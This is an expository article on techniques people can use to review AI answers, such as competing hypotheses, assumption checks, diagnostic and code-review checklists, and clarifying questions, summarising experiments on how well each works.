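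The experiment is better evidence about how analysts use ACH in practice than about the method as designed. Dhami and colleagues found that only five of the 25 trained analysts counted just the evidence against each tribe. Another 19 counted evidence on both sides, which is closer to Bayesian updating. Nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table. Only three used the base rates, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained analysts, so ACH may have distracted the analysts from information they would otherwise have used.

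The analysts who ignored the scoring rule may have been right to do so. In a later test of 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets, about two-thirds weighed evidence both for and against each hypothesis. Of these, 98% changed their answer when a change in the credibility of the evidence called for it. Only a third of those who relied on evidence against the hypotheses changed theirs, but there were just nine people in that group.

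### Are these fair tests?

Defenders of ACH can reply that real intelligence problems are very different from the tribe problem. Analysts rarely have exact percentages or a complete list of hypotheses, and their sources may be mistaken or lying. A method for sorting through large amounts of unreliable information might not show its value on a tidy puzzle.

Karvetski and Mandel used more realistic evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020). They asked 227 Canadian graduates whether suspects in graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check with a conclusion such as "likely", and statements from two informants with reliability ratings. The cases had no correct answers, so they tested whether people's judgements were consistent with each other and with their own interpretation of the evidence.

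ACH didn't help on any of these measures. People who used it judged mirror-image pairs of cases slightly less consistently, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also let a statement they considered no more reliable than a coin toss, and therefore worthless as evidence, affect their ratings about 30% as much as one they considered certain. At that rate, three worthless statements could roughly cancel out one completely reliable one.

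Defenders of ACH could object to this experiment too, because the participants were not analysts and learned ACH from brief instructions. But Karvetski and Mandel also cite a test with a more realistic scenario, adapted from American intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. That test used the version of ACH taught to British intelligence staff. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people read the evidence, though the test could have missed a moderate benefit because the groups were small.

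Dhami and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect ACH to help with messy problems if it doesn't help with simple ones. That is reasonable for weighing evidence, but it has little bearing on finding hypotheses. The tribe problem listed all four tribes and the graffiti cases listed both explanations, so neither experiment could show whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed. That may be the help a reviewer of an AI answer needs most.

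A reviewer who only wants to resist a favoured answer may not need a table. Dhami and colleagues recommend variations on "consider the opposite". They cite an experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which people were less inclined to dismiss conflicting evidence after imagining how they would have reacted if the evidence had pointed the other way. For example, a reviewer impressed by a trial that supports the model's answer could ask whether they would trust the same trial if it had found the opposite.

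### Assigned and genuine dissent

Groups can also use devil's advocacy, in which one member argues against the answer the group favours, whatever they actually believe. A 2023 review of the evidence on three popular techniques for analysts found support for devil's advocacy and brainstorming, but not for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

An assigned critic can also backfire. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed with the group. Genuine dissenters led others to think more originally, while devil's advocates tended to make people think of more arguments for the view they already held. This is perhaps because everyone knows the advocate is playing a part, so they rehearse their replies instead of reconsidering. The finding is consistent with the review, because an assigned critic may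 be better than no critic but worse than a colleague who really disagrees.

A chatbot told to argue against its own answer is also an assigned critic. It would have objected to a correct answer too, so its objections are weak evidence of a mistake. Another person or a different model that reached a different answer without seeing the first is closer to a genuine dissenter.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

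Doctors usually ask what else could be true by writing a differential diagnosis. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of whether asking for one helps and whether supplying one helps. The researchers gave 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin six simulated patients with shortness of breath. For each patient, the students could order any of 30 tests before giving a final diagnosis.

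One group of students gave only a final diagnosis. A second group also had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A third group got the same instruction and a printed list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right one for only three of the six patients. The researchers warned this group that the list might be incomplete.

| | Final diagnosis only | Asked for alternatives | List with the right diagnosis | List without the right diagnosis |
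|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right final diagnosis | 49% | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| Student wrote down the right diagnosis as a possibility | – | 69% | 89% | 66% |
| Average confidence (10 to 100) | 59 | 65 | 73 | 68 |
| Average time per case (minutes) | 2:59 | 3:28 | 3:52 | 4:20 |

Students were significantly more accurate only when they had a list that contained the right diagnosis. Just asking them for alternatives, as many general checklists do with the line "What else could it be?", had no clear effect. Students who had to write down alternatives came up with three or four on average, whether or not they had a list. They also ordered about as many tests as students who gave only a final diagnosis, so thinking of alternatives doesn't seem to have led them to look for more evidence.

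The table roughly shows where the question failed. Students who were asked for alternatives but had no list never wrote down the right diagnosis in 31% of cases. In roughly another 16%, they wrote it down but chose something else (69% minus 53%, assuming that everyone who gave the right final diagnosis had written it down first). So failing to think of the answer was about twice as common as thinking of it and rejecting it. When the printed list included the right diagnosis, failures to write it down fell to 11%, while rejections hardly changed, at 14%.

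Students who used the incomplete list were no more accurate than those who gave only a final diagnosis, but they were significantly more confident. Going through 17 possibilities may feel thorough even when the right diagnosis isn't among them.

Whether a list is worth using depends on how often it contains the answer. If that happens in a share c of cases, the experiment's averages predict this accuracy:

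0.75c + 0.43(1 − c)

If a list included the right diagnosis half the time, students using it would be correct 59% of the time. To match the 49% accuracy of students who had no list, it would have to include the right diagnosis in about 19% of cases. Most sensible lists should meet that threshold, so an incomplete list can still do more good than harm. But it will tend to miss rare conditions, which are the ones doctors are least likely to think of themselves.

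The participants were students working on fairly typical cases, and experienced doctors might need less help thinking of the right diagnosis. Kämmer and colleagues also cite research suggesting that alternatives improve accuracy only when doctors consider them early. Reviewers often start thinking about alternatives only after reading the model's answer, which may be too late. When they can, they should list a few possibilities before reading it.

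### Getting alternatives from a model

A reviewer who isn't an expert may do no better than the students at thinking of the right answer. For common problems, they can use a list written by experts, such as the possible causes of a symptom in a medical handbook or of an error message in a software manual. Otherwise, the obvious source of alternatives is a model.

Models can be good at suggesting what else could be true. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on HypoArena, a set of 988 cases from six fields, including finance, computer failures and accident investigations. The researchers removed the conclusions from documents such as research papers and accident reports, then asked the models to suggest hypotheses from the remaining facts. For example, a model given sudden server errors and fragments of the logs might suggest a memory leak or two processes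 blocking each other.

Another model compared the suggestions in pairs and assessed which were better grounded, more insightful and more useful. In the accident, finance and computer cases, it also assessed how wide a range of explanations they covered. The researchers turned the results into ratings, from 1,290 for the weakest model to 1,654 for the strongest. Hypotheses drawn from the original documents scored 1,591, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but ahead of the other 12 models. In accident investigations, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than those hypotheses. Human experts judged 1,500 of the comparisons and ranked the models in nearly the same order overall, though they agreed less closely in biomedicine.

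These ratings measure whether the hypotheses looked good, not whether they included the true explanation. A model could score well by listing four sensible causes of a server failure and still leave out the real one. A reviewer would then have the same problem as with the list that lacked the right diagnosis.

Zhong and colleagues also let the models choose from 12 structured analytic techniques, including ACH, before they answered. The effect ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, to a loss of nearly 60 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest. But across all the models, there was almost no relationship between ability and how much the techniques helped. One problem was what the researchers call "candidate compression", which presumably means that the procedure left the model with fewer hypotheses. So telling a model to "use ACH" does not reliably produce better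 alternatives, just as training analysts in ACH did not reliably improve their judgements.

If a model got the answer wrong because it lacks some piece of knowledge, the alternatives it lists may have the same gap. Asking a different model may help if the two have different gaps. It also makes sense to start a new conversation and give the facts without the first answer, so that the first answer doesn't bias the response.

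Even with a good list of alternatives, the reviewer still has to choose between them. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and the alternatives it lists include the right answer for 12 of those 20. If the reviewer recognises the right answer 70% of the time, they will correct about eight errors. But if they also replace 10% of the model's 80 right answers with wrong alternatives, they will introduce eight new errors and gain almost nothing.

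In this example, the reviewer preferring an alternative is still evidence that the model is wrong. The reviewer does so for 42% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.2, so the model is wrong about half the time when this happens. As with any other disagreement, the reviewer should check before switching.

There is little evidence on how people choose between rival AI answers. In the trivia tournament, players often missed a right answer from one AI when the other agreed with their own wrong answer. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), an interface showed people ten responses to the same prompt, such as "Who invented the lightbulb?" Some compared the responses and took agreement as a sign of accuracy. One participant said that having ten gave them "a little bit more confirmation".

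Asking a model the same question ten times may not reveal the alternatives, because its responses aren't independent. Several inventors have a claim to the lightbulb, but a model could name Thomas Edison every time and leave out the others. A reviewer who wants alternatives should ask for them directly and ask what evidence would tell them apart. If an online shop's sales have fallen, for example, a model might suggest a price rise, a broken payment page or a new competitor. A broken page would show up as customers filling their baskets and then failing to pay, so the reviewer should check the shop's records for that pattern.

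## Asking what the answer assumes

A model's advice can be wrong even when every statement in its answer is true, because the advice may depend on a condition that the answer doesn't mention. Suppose someone has £10,000 in savings and owes £10,000, due in a year. They ask a model whether to repay the loan now, and the model's answer is yes. The loan costs 6% a year and the savings earn 4%, so the borrower would avoid £600 of interest and give up £400, saving about £200. The rates and the arithmetic are correct, but if the lender charges a 3% fee for early repayment, the borrower will owe a £300 fee, which is more than the saving.

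To catch this problem, reviewers need to ask what has to be true for the answer to be right. Checking the stated facts won't reveal it, and asking what else could be true may not help, because a reviewer has little reason to prefer "no" until they know about the fee.

### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts do this with a key assumptions check, one of the structured analytic techniques in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009). An online summary, *Key Assumptions Check*, describes four steps, which work for an AI answer with little change:

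1. Write down the conclusion.
2. List everything that must be true for it to hold, including what nobody has stated.
3. Ask how you know each item, and whether it holds in all circumstances or used to be true and no longer is.
4. Mark the items that would overturn the conclusion if they were false, and work out what information would show that they are.

For the loan, the conclusion is "repay now", and the rest of the check might look like this.

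| What must be true | How do we know? | What if it is false? |
|---|---|---|
| The loan costs more than the savings earn | The borrower gave both rates | Repaying loses money |
| The lender charges no early repayment fee | Nobody has checked | A fee above £200 overturns the answer |
| The borrower can withdraw the savings without a penalty | Nobody has checked | A penalty above £200 overturns the answer |
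| The borrower won't need the money this year | Only the borrower can say | They may have to borrow again at a higher rate |
| The borrower pays no tax on the savings interest | Nobody has checked | Repaying saves even more, so the answer stands |

Almost every answer depends on some assumption, so the reply to "Does this make assumptions?" will be yes for right and wrong answers alike, and that yes has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The check becomes informative when the reviewer finds out whether a critical assumption holds.

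The last step shows which assumption to check first. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the loan has no fee, a 95% chance that the savings are free to withdraw, and a 95% chance that the borrower won't need them. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 54%. Confirming that there is no fee raises it to 90%, while confirming either of the others raises it only to 57%, so the reviewer should start with the loan agreement.

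The summary's example is the hunt for a sniper around Washington, DC, in 2002. The working assumption was that the sniper was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. Someone checking this assumption would have noted that ruling out other suspects carried some risk, and that the suburbs had more than 70,000 registered white vans. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue car. The example illustrates the method but doesn't test it, since its author knew how the case had ended.

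The second step is probably the hardest for a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. Someone who has never heard of early repayment fees won't list them. But they can ask the model under what conditions its answer would be wrong. If the reply mentions the fees, the reviewer can look them up, even if the reply doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

Models also list too many assumptions. *Key Assumptions Check* describes a 2025 experiment in which Scott Roberts used GPT-4 to find the assumptions in a report on North Korean IT workers. GPT-4 listed about 30, of "varying quality", and often missed relevant evidence elsewhere in the report because the program gave it the report in pieces. Current models can read a whole report at once, which should remove that cause of false alarms.

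### RAND's review of 63 intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies have taught the key assumptions check for years without much evidence that it makes analysts more accurate. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a RAND study, examined 63 reports from American intelligence agencies. Only 18 explicitly used a structured analytic technique, most often alternative scenarios, and just one was built around a key assumptions check.

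In that report, analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each, they weighed the evidence on both sides, noted what they didn't know, considered what would follow if the assumption was wrong, and asked whether it had once been true but no longer was. In an appendix, they gave their confidence in each assumption, rated how much the conclusion depended on it, and recorded dissenting views.

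Artner and colleagues thought that reports using structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes, and that assumption checks separated assumptions from judgements particularly clearly. They thought a check would have improved one memo, which rested on a crucial assumption they considered open to challenge. Many reports from one of the agencies listed their key assumptions at the start but offered no alternative hypotheses. Such a list completes the second step of the check, but the later steps may not have been done.

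The review did not examine whether the reports were accurate, and reading them could not have shown that the techniques made them accurate. An assumptions check can leave no trace in the finished text, so analysts may have done one for some of the reports that don't show it. Analysts who used a technique might have reached the same conclusion without it.

Analysts also choose when to use a technique. Suppose they are right about 80% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and a technique raises either figure by five percentage points. If they use it only on hard questions, reports that use it will be right 55% of the time and reports that don't will be right 80% of the time, so the technique will look harmful even though it works. Artner and colleagues recommend experiments that compare groups of analysts who use a technique with groups who don't.

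### Assumption questions and what-if questions

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on people reviewing AI writing. They gave 214 online participants five tasks, starting with a simple library notice. For each task, GPT-4o had produced a plan of four to six steps and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

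Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready they were to use. One group then went straight on to a final rating and written feedback. The other three groups first had to answer questions about the plan, which makes the questions cognitive forcing functions:

- The assumptions group picked at least one step and said what it assumed, choosing from two options or writing their own.
- The what-if group picked the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed.
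- The third group answered the assumption questions and then the what-if questions.

The researchers measured overreliance by using the written feedback on the three faulty plans and drafts to see whether participants had accepted them despite the planted error.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. The difference was statistically significant but small (Cramér's V of 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). Given the sizes of the two groups, that corresponds to a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points, unless overreliance was very rare or very common. No other difference in overreliance was significant. So the experiment suggests that assumption questions work better than what-if questions, but this comparison doesn't show that they work better than no questions at all.

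An appendix to the paper makes the result harder to interpret. After adjustment for the task and for differences between participants, the accuracy reported there is 33% in the assumptions group, 42% with both sets of questions, 52% with none and 58% with what-if questions, which reverses the order in the main results. The most likely explanation is that these figures are error rates. The appendix also shows participants doing better on the tasks with planted errors, the opposite of the main results, and its discussion presents the low figure for the assumptions group as a good result. If the figures are error rates, assumption questions did better than no questions, but only one of the appendix's two tests of that difference is significant.

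### Why assumption questions may have done better

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that assumptions are easier to examine because each one belongs to a step in the plan. A what-if question requires people to imagine a different plan and work out how it would change the draft.

The wording of the questions probably mattered too. GPT-4o wrote the options for the assumption questions, and some of those options nearly identified the planted error.

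| Task | Planted error | Assumption offered as an option |
|---|---|---|
| Report on reviews of an app | The plan emphasises praise, though many reviews are negative | Highlighting positives matters most because it keeps the team confident |
| Summary of a council meeting for the mayor | The plan leaves out action items, which the task asks for | Action items are not what the mayor needs to know about |
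| Summary of new findings about Anne Frank's death | The plan adds themes such as the importance of her diary | These readers need to hear about her emotional strength and legacy |

A participant who read the second option and remembered the instructions had practically found the error. The what-if questions contained no such hints. They also didn't help participants find a missing step, because nobody can choose a missing step as the most critical one. Even when the faulty step was on the list, asking what would happen if it failed tests its importance rather than its correctness. For example, reading the app reviews is essential to a report on them, but imagining that step going wrong doesn't help a participant judge the decision to emphasise praise.

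Answering both sets of questions brought no clear extra benefit. Ghosh and colleagues think the second set may have given people too much to pay attention to. The two sets may also have overlapped. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both kinds, many used the what-if questions to check the plan's logic again instead of imagining a different outcome.

The extra questions didn't make the tasks feel significantly harder overall. Participants rated the assumption questions the least demanding, but significantly so only compared with answering both sets of questions.

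Ghosh and colleagues also report, on weak evidence, that users found what-if questions more helpful than assumption questions, even though the what-if questions worked less well. The ratings for the two kinds of question did not differ significantly, and participants rated the combination more helpful than either. In the interviews, six people liked the assumption questions best and four preferred the what-if questions.

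The interviews suggest why someone might prefer what-if questions. One participant said they "made me test the AI's reasoning", and others felt they were thinking more deeply. Effort can feel like progress even when it doesn't uncover an error, much as the medical students with an incomplete list of diagnoses became more confident without becoming more accurate. Other participants disliked the effort, and one said the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process".

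People who liked the assumption questions tended to say the questions gave them somewhere to start. One person had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to check it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source material. Both kinds of question sent people back to plans and sources they had skipped, which may be a large part of the questions' value.

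These were all writing tasks, and few of the drafts were clearly right or wrong. A reasonable editor might keep the sentence about Anne Frank's diary, but the researchers counted it as part of an error. The draft about the council meeting also says the vote was unanimous, which the minutes don't state. A participant who objected to that but overlooked the missing action items would not have caught the planted error. The experiment therefore gives little guidance on a question like the borrower's, where the right answer depends on one unmentioned fee.

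### When the model asks first

Chatbots increasingly respond to a request with a clarifying question before answering it. This should reduce hidden assumptions, since the user has said more clearly what they want. But it may also affect how carefully the user reads the answer.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people and six everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Each decision had three parts, and each part had a firm requirement and a preference that the user had not yet stated. For a smart lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the matching preference was whether to install it oneself or have someone else do so.

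Half the participants got an answer immediately. The others first answered two clarifying questions, each about a preference in one part of the decision. Everyone reviewed three answers, two of which each broke one requirement. For participants who had answered questions, one error was in a part that a question had covered and the other was in the part that no question had covered. Every answer respected their stated preferences. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might get one they could install, but with a two-week delivery time. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find every error by comparing the answer with the list.

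People who had answered clarifying questions accepted 52% of the wrong answers unchanged, compared with 39% for those who had not. They also spent an average of 55 seconds reading, compared with 81, and felt less need to double-check. The two groups' general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. People who had answered questions also accepted more of the correct answers, 76% compared with 61%, and requested fewer changes based on personal preference, because the answers suited them better. Grouping the wrong answers by where the error was reveals the harm.

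| | No clarifying questions | Error in a part a question covered | Error in the part no question covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer unchanged | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Accepted the paragraph with the error | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Described the error when asking for changes | 38% | 23% | 37% |

People caught errors in the part that no question covered about as often as the group without questions did. The additional errors they missed were mostly in the parts that the model had asked about. Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations, which their experiment can't distinguish. Answering a question about installation may make people feel that everything about installation is settled, even the deadline, which the question didn't mention. Or they may read a paragraph less critically because it reflects their own choice.

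At the end of the study, the researchers explained each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it at the time. Participants who said they had noticed the error still accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected a problem accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing. Hindsight may have influenced these reports, since participants gave them after hearing the explanation, but they suggest that a vague suspicion rarely leads to a correction.

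An assumption that nobody asked about may be most dangerous when it is close to something that somebody did ask about. A clarifying question doesn't seem to make people less careful about unrelated parts of the answer, although they still failed to describe most of the errors there. Unstated conditions are probably harder to catch than the errors in this study, because people can't check them against a list on the screen. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a factual error that contradicted the sources.

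A reviewer who has answered a clarifying question should therefore run the assumptions check on that topic first. If the borrower had replied to such a question that they wanted to keep £2,000 for emergencies, the model would have advised them to repay £8,000 and save £160. That advice fits the borrower's wishes better, but a 3% fee would still cost them £240.

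## Checklists from medicine and code review

A reviewer who checks many similar answers can collect useful questions into a checklist. A general checklist contains reminders to doubt one's reasoning, such as "Am I sure?" and "What have I missed?" A content checklist names specific items to inspect in the subject matter.

Suppose a British shop uses a model to write its invoices, and one invoice charges 20% VAT on a child's car seat, which should be taxed at 5%. A general checklist will help if it makes the reviewer look again and notice the tax. A content checklist with the item "Is the VAT rate right for each product?" directs the reviewer to check the rate. But a reviewer who believes that every product is taxed at 20% will miss the error with either checklist, because they will feel sure of the invoice and tick the item.

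Which checklist works depends partly on why reviewers miss errors. Doctors have argued about this for years, and much of the evidence comes from medicine.

### SLOW, a list of reminders

SLOW is a general checklist for doctors, with a prompt for each letter. The wording below comes from AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality. The last column shows the bias that the checklist's designers meant each prompt to counter.

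| Letter | Prompt | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| S | Sure about that? Why? | Overconfidence and hindsight |
| L | Look at the data. What is lacking? Does it all link together? | Several |
| O | What if the opposite is true? | Anchoring on a first impression |
| W | What is the worst case? What else could this be? | Ending the search after finding one explanation |

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomized trial of SLOW, run by its designers. Participants ranged from medical students to senior doctors and worked through ten short online cases, each containing a trap for a particular bias. One group had to complete an on-screen SLOW checklist after each case before moving on. That group got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for the group without the checklist, but the difference was not significant.

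The trial was smaller than planned, because only 76 of the 300 recruits gave usable answers. Even so, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases with SLOW to 0.45 more, so SLOW is unlikely to help with more than about half a case in ten. Participants with SLOW took only about two minutes longer than the others (about 25 versus 23), so some may have clicked through the prompts without thinking about them.

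O'Sullivan and Schofield also asked 20 students and doctors, most of them using SLOW, to think aloud as they solved the cases, and these results were more encouraging. Some people went back to the start of a case and saw it differently. Considering the opposite often led to a safer plan for the patient even when the diagnosis was still wrong, a benefit that a score for correct diagnoses would not capture. Similarly, a reviewer who can't find anything wrong with a model's answer might decide to use it in a way that is easy to reverse.

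Another general checklist, TWED, stands for threat, what else, evidence and dispositional factors, such as being tired or working on a chaotic ward. Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues describe two tests with conflicting results in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*. In one, with five cases, people who used TWED scored 18.5 out of 50 and the others scored 12.5. The other, with ten cases, found no improvement. According to *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, the students who did better in the five-case test had also learned about cognitive biases, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference.

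### A list of features to inspect

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. A content checklist suits ECGs because every tracing has the same features, and a reader who spots one abnormality can easily overlook another. One checklist for doctors covers six of these features.

| Feature | What the reader checks |
|---|---|
| Rate | How fast the heart is beating |
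| Rhythm | Whether the beats are regular and start in the right place |
| Axis | The overall direction in which the electrical signal travels |
| Hypertrophy | Signs that the heart muscle has thickened |
| Ischemia | Signs that the muscle isn't getting enough blood |
| Intervals | The time between the parts of each beat |

In several trials by Sibbald and colleagues, doctors who checked their readings against this list made fewer errors. Al-Khafaji and colleagues report that in a randomized trial, readers corrected 27% of their errors with a checklist and 4% without one.

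Sibbald and colleagues then compared the two kinds of checklist. They gave 20 ECGs to 61 doctors in training, who wrote an interpretation of each and then checked it. One group was told only to check carefully, another used a general checklist of common biases, and a third used the list of features. The three groups made about the same number of errors.

The main problem was that people rarely changed their minds, revising only 97 of 1,220 interpretations (8%). Those 97 averaged 1.87 errors before revision and 1.86 after, so the changes added about as many errors as they removed.

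Half of the ECGs came with patient histories designed to encourage a bias, for example by suggesting a plausible but wrong diagnosis. If general checklists work by countering bias, they should have helped most on these ECGs, but doctors who used the bias checklist did no better on them than the other doctors.

The earlier trials may have succeeded because they used harder tracings. In one of them, readers made almost three times as many errors per ECG, so there were more to catch. AHRQ describes a similar pattern in an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues with medical students. On difficult cases, a supplied list of possible diagnoses improved accuracy, but a general checklist did not. On easy cases, checklists made the students less accurate.

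The timing of the checklist may also matter. In an older ECG experiment, readers who went through the features systematically before forming any hypothesis made more errors. In the successful trials, people formed a view and then checked it.

### A trial with real patients

Nearly all of these experiments used written cases, but researchers at the University of Iowa tried a content checklist with 14 doctors and 100 patients in an emergency department and a walk-in clinic. Seven of the doctors examined each of their patients and then read aloud a card listing possible causes of the symptom, usually with the patient listening. The cards listed an average of 22 diagnoses, with symbols marking those that doctors often miss and those that are dangerous to miss. The other seven doctors worked as usual. A month later, the researchers used medical records and phone calls to find out which diagnoses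 had been wrong.

The average error rate was 11.2% for doctors with the cards and 17.8% for those without, but the difference was not statistically significant. This was a pilot, and the researchers calculated that a reliable test would need 230 patients in each group. In the emergency department alone, the rates were 19% with the cards and 45% without. That difference just reached significance, but the comparison involved only five doctors.

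Reading a card at the bedside took 80 seconds on average and raised the number of diagnoses a doctor was considering from 4.3 to 6.5. But only one doctor replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one, and none abandoned a correct diagnosis. The doctor who corrected the diagnosis had blamed a patient's swollen legs on kidney failure, and saw on the card that medication could be the cause. The patient stopped taking two drugs and the swelling went away.

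If the cards had caused the whole difference in error rates, they would have prevented three or four errors among the 53 patients in that group. The doctors' changes account for only one of those errors. The rest of the difference was probably due to chance, unless knowing that a card was coming made doctors think harder from the start.

### What the trials add up to

Al-Khafaji and colleagues reviewed 25 diagnostic checklists. Researchers had tested 14 of them for their effect on errors. Seven reduced errors, six did not, and one had mixed results.

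The reviewers also sorted the checklists by content. "Task" items are things to do, such as measuring the heart rate or examining a particular part of an X-ray. "Cognitive" items include reminders about bias and lists of diagnoses. Some studies fall into both categories.

| | Studies that found fewer errors with task items | Studies that found fewer errors with cognitive items |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 5 of 7 | 4 of 10 |
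| Randomized trials only | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

This evidence favours task items, which give people specific things to do, but less strongly than it seems to. Four of the five successes for task items came from Sibbald and colleagues, so they are not very independent of each other. Improvements were also more common in before-and-after studies (four of five) than in randomized trials (two of six). Some of the gain in before-and-after studies may come from checking the answer a second time, and that design can't separate this from the effect of the list.

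### Biased thinking or missing knowledge?

General checklists make the most sense if doctors usually have the knowledge they need but use it badly. *10 tips for clinical educators* attributes diagnostic errors largely to bias rather than gaps in knowledge. O'Sullivan and Schofield cite an estimate that cognitive factors contribute to up to 75% of errors in internal medicine. They designed their cases to need no advanced knowledge, but experienced doctors still made the same mistakes as students.

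Critics think missing knowledge is the larger problem. One review of chronic lung disease patients' records found that it was the main cause of poor care. Experience also helped far more than either checklist in the ECG comparison, where senior trainees made 0.6 errors per tracing and first-year trainees made 1.5. Recognising a bias doesn't supply the right answer either, because a doctor who realises they settled on pneumonia too quickly still has to know what else causes those symptoms.

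The two sides can also describe the same mistake differently. A doctor who has never heard of a disease and one who stops thinking too soon will both fail to consider it, and someone who reads the record afterwards may call either error "premature closure". Even specialists in cognitive bias have trouble agreeing on which bias a case shows.

In the SLOW case about base rates, 99% of participants gave a wrong answer. Base-rate neglect appears on most lists of biases, but many doctors may never have learned the calculation that combines how common a disease is with the accuracy of a test, and asking them whether they are sure won't teach it to them.

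An experiment in code review separates the two explanations better than most of the medical trials. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. It wrote users' email addresses and unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

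One group reviewed the code without special instructions. The other three were told to look for security problems, and two of these also each had a checklist. The longer checklist had 22 questions, including some that didn't apply to the code. The shorter one had seven, all relevant.

| Flaw | No instruction | Told to look for security problems | Instruction and 22 questions | Instruction and 7 questions |
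|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the error log | 3% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Use of MD5 | 21% | 61% | 57% | 68% |

The instruction tripled the share of people who found at least one flaw, from 24% to 72%. Braz and colleagues report that it made people eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The checklists added no statistically significant benefit, though with around 40 people in each group the experiment could have missed a useful one. It also measured only whether people found the flaws, so it doesn't show whether the instruction led to more false alarms.

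The instruction told people what kind of error to look for, which may be why it worked when general reminders in medicine did not.

Participants' explanations suggest that attention mattered for spotting the password in the log and knowledge for spotting MD5. Without the instruction, people most often said they missed the password because they were concentrating on something other than security, and missed MD5 because they lacked knowledge. Among those who had the instruction but no checklist, most who missed the password said they had overlooked it, while most who missed MD5 said they didn't know enough.

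The checklists helped some people remember what they already knew. One participant hadn't noticed which method the code used, but "remembered the issue about the md5 algorithm" after reading the relevant question. Another read the same list and decided that MD5 was a good choice.

A content checklist can help the second person only if it includes the missing fact. "Does the code use MD5, which is no longer secure?" is better than "Is the password method secure?" Similarly, the invoice checklist should list the products that carry 5% VAT instead of asking whether the rate is right.

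### Giving code reviewers a way to read

Programmers have tried several ways of organising a review. In ad hoc reading, reviewers look for problems however they like. A checklist tells them what to look for, while a guided checklist also tells them where and in what order. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the role of someone with an interest in the program, such as a tester or a user, and does a task from that role.

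Studies comparing plain checklists with ad hoc reading have had mixed results. Braz and colleagues cite one in which students using a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, and three that found no significant difference.

In 2022, researchers tested ad hoc reading, a checklist and a guided checklist on 70 developers at an outsourcing company in India. Both checklists had the same 18 items. The guided version took reviewers through the program one part at a time, highlighting the code and showing only the items that applied to it. Everyone reviewed a small change with three defects and two large changes with nine or ten defects.

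The guided checklist seemed to help people find more defects in the small change, but in the more difficult of the large changes, people with the plain checklist found more defects, and faster. The researchers suggest that step-by-step guidance suits a short review but becomes overwhelming in a long one, where reviewers need freedom to move around. Over the whole experiment, people with the guided checklist took about half an hour longer.

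These differences are weak evidence, because nearly all reviewers found few defects. On average, they caught 12.5% of the defects in the small change and 2.4% in the large, difficult one, or about one defect for every four reviewers. The researchers made at least a dozen comparisons, so one or two apparent effects could easily be due to chance. The benefit in the small change disappeared when they adjusted for factors such as stress and time spent on the review.

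Most of the developers had little experience reviewing code, and many didn't understand what they were reading. They correctly answered fewer than half of the comprehension questions about the large changes. A checklist is little use to someone who can't follow the work, and a reviewer reading a model's answer in an unfamiliar field may have the same problem.

Perspective-based reading deals with this problem by making reviewers work out what the code does. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, tested it with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, who reviewed code in pairs. With the checklist, both members of a pair had the same 27 questions, such as whether the code declares every variable before using it. With perspective-based reading, they had different jobs:

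- The code analyst wrote a description of what each function does and compared it with the specification.
- The tester made up test cases, worked through the code by hand and compared the results with the specification.

Laitenberger and colleagues ran a study three times, with 20 developers each time. In the combined results, pairs found more defects with perspective-based reading and spent less effort on each one. But the study doesn't show which part of the method helped. It may have been writing something down or having two people look for different things. The study also had no group that read ad hoc.

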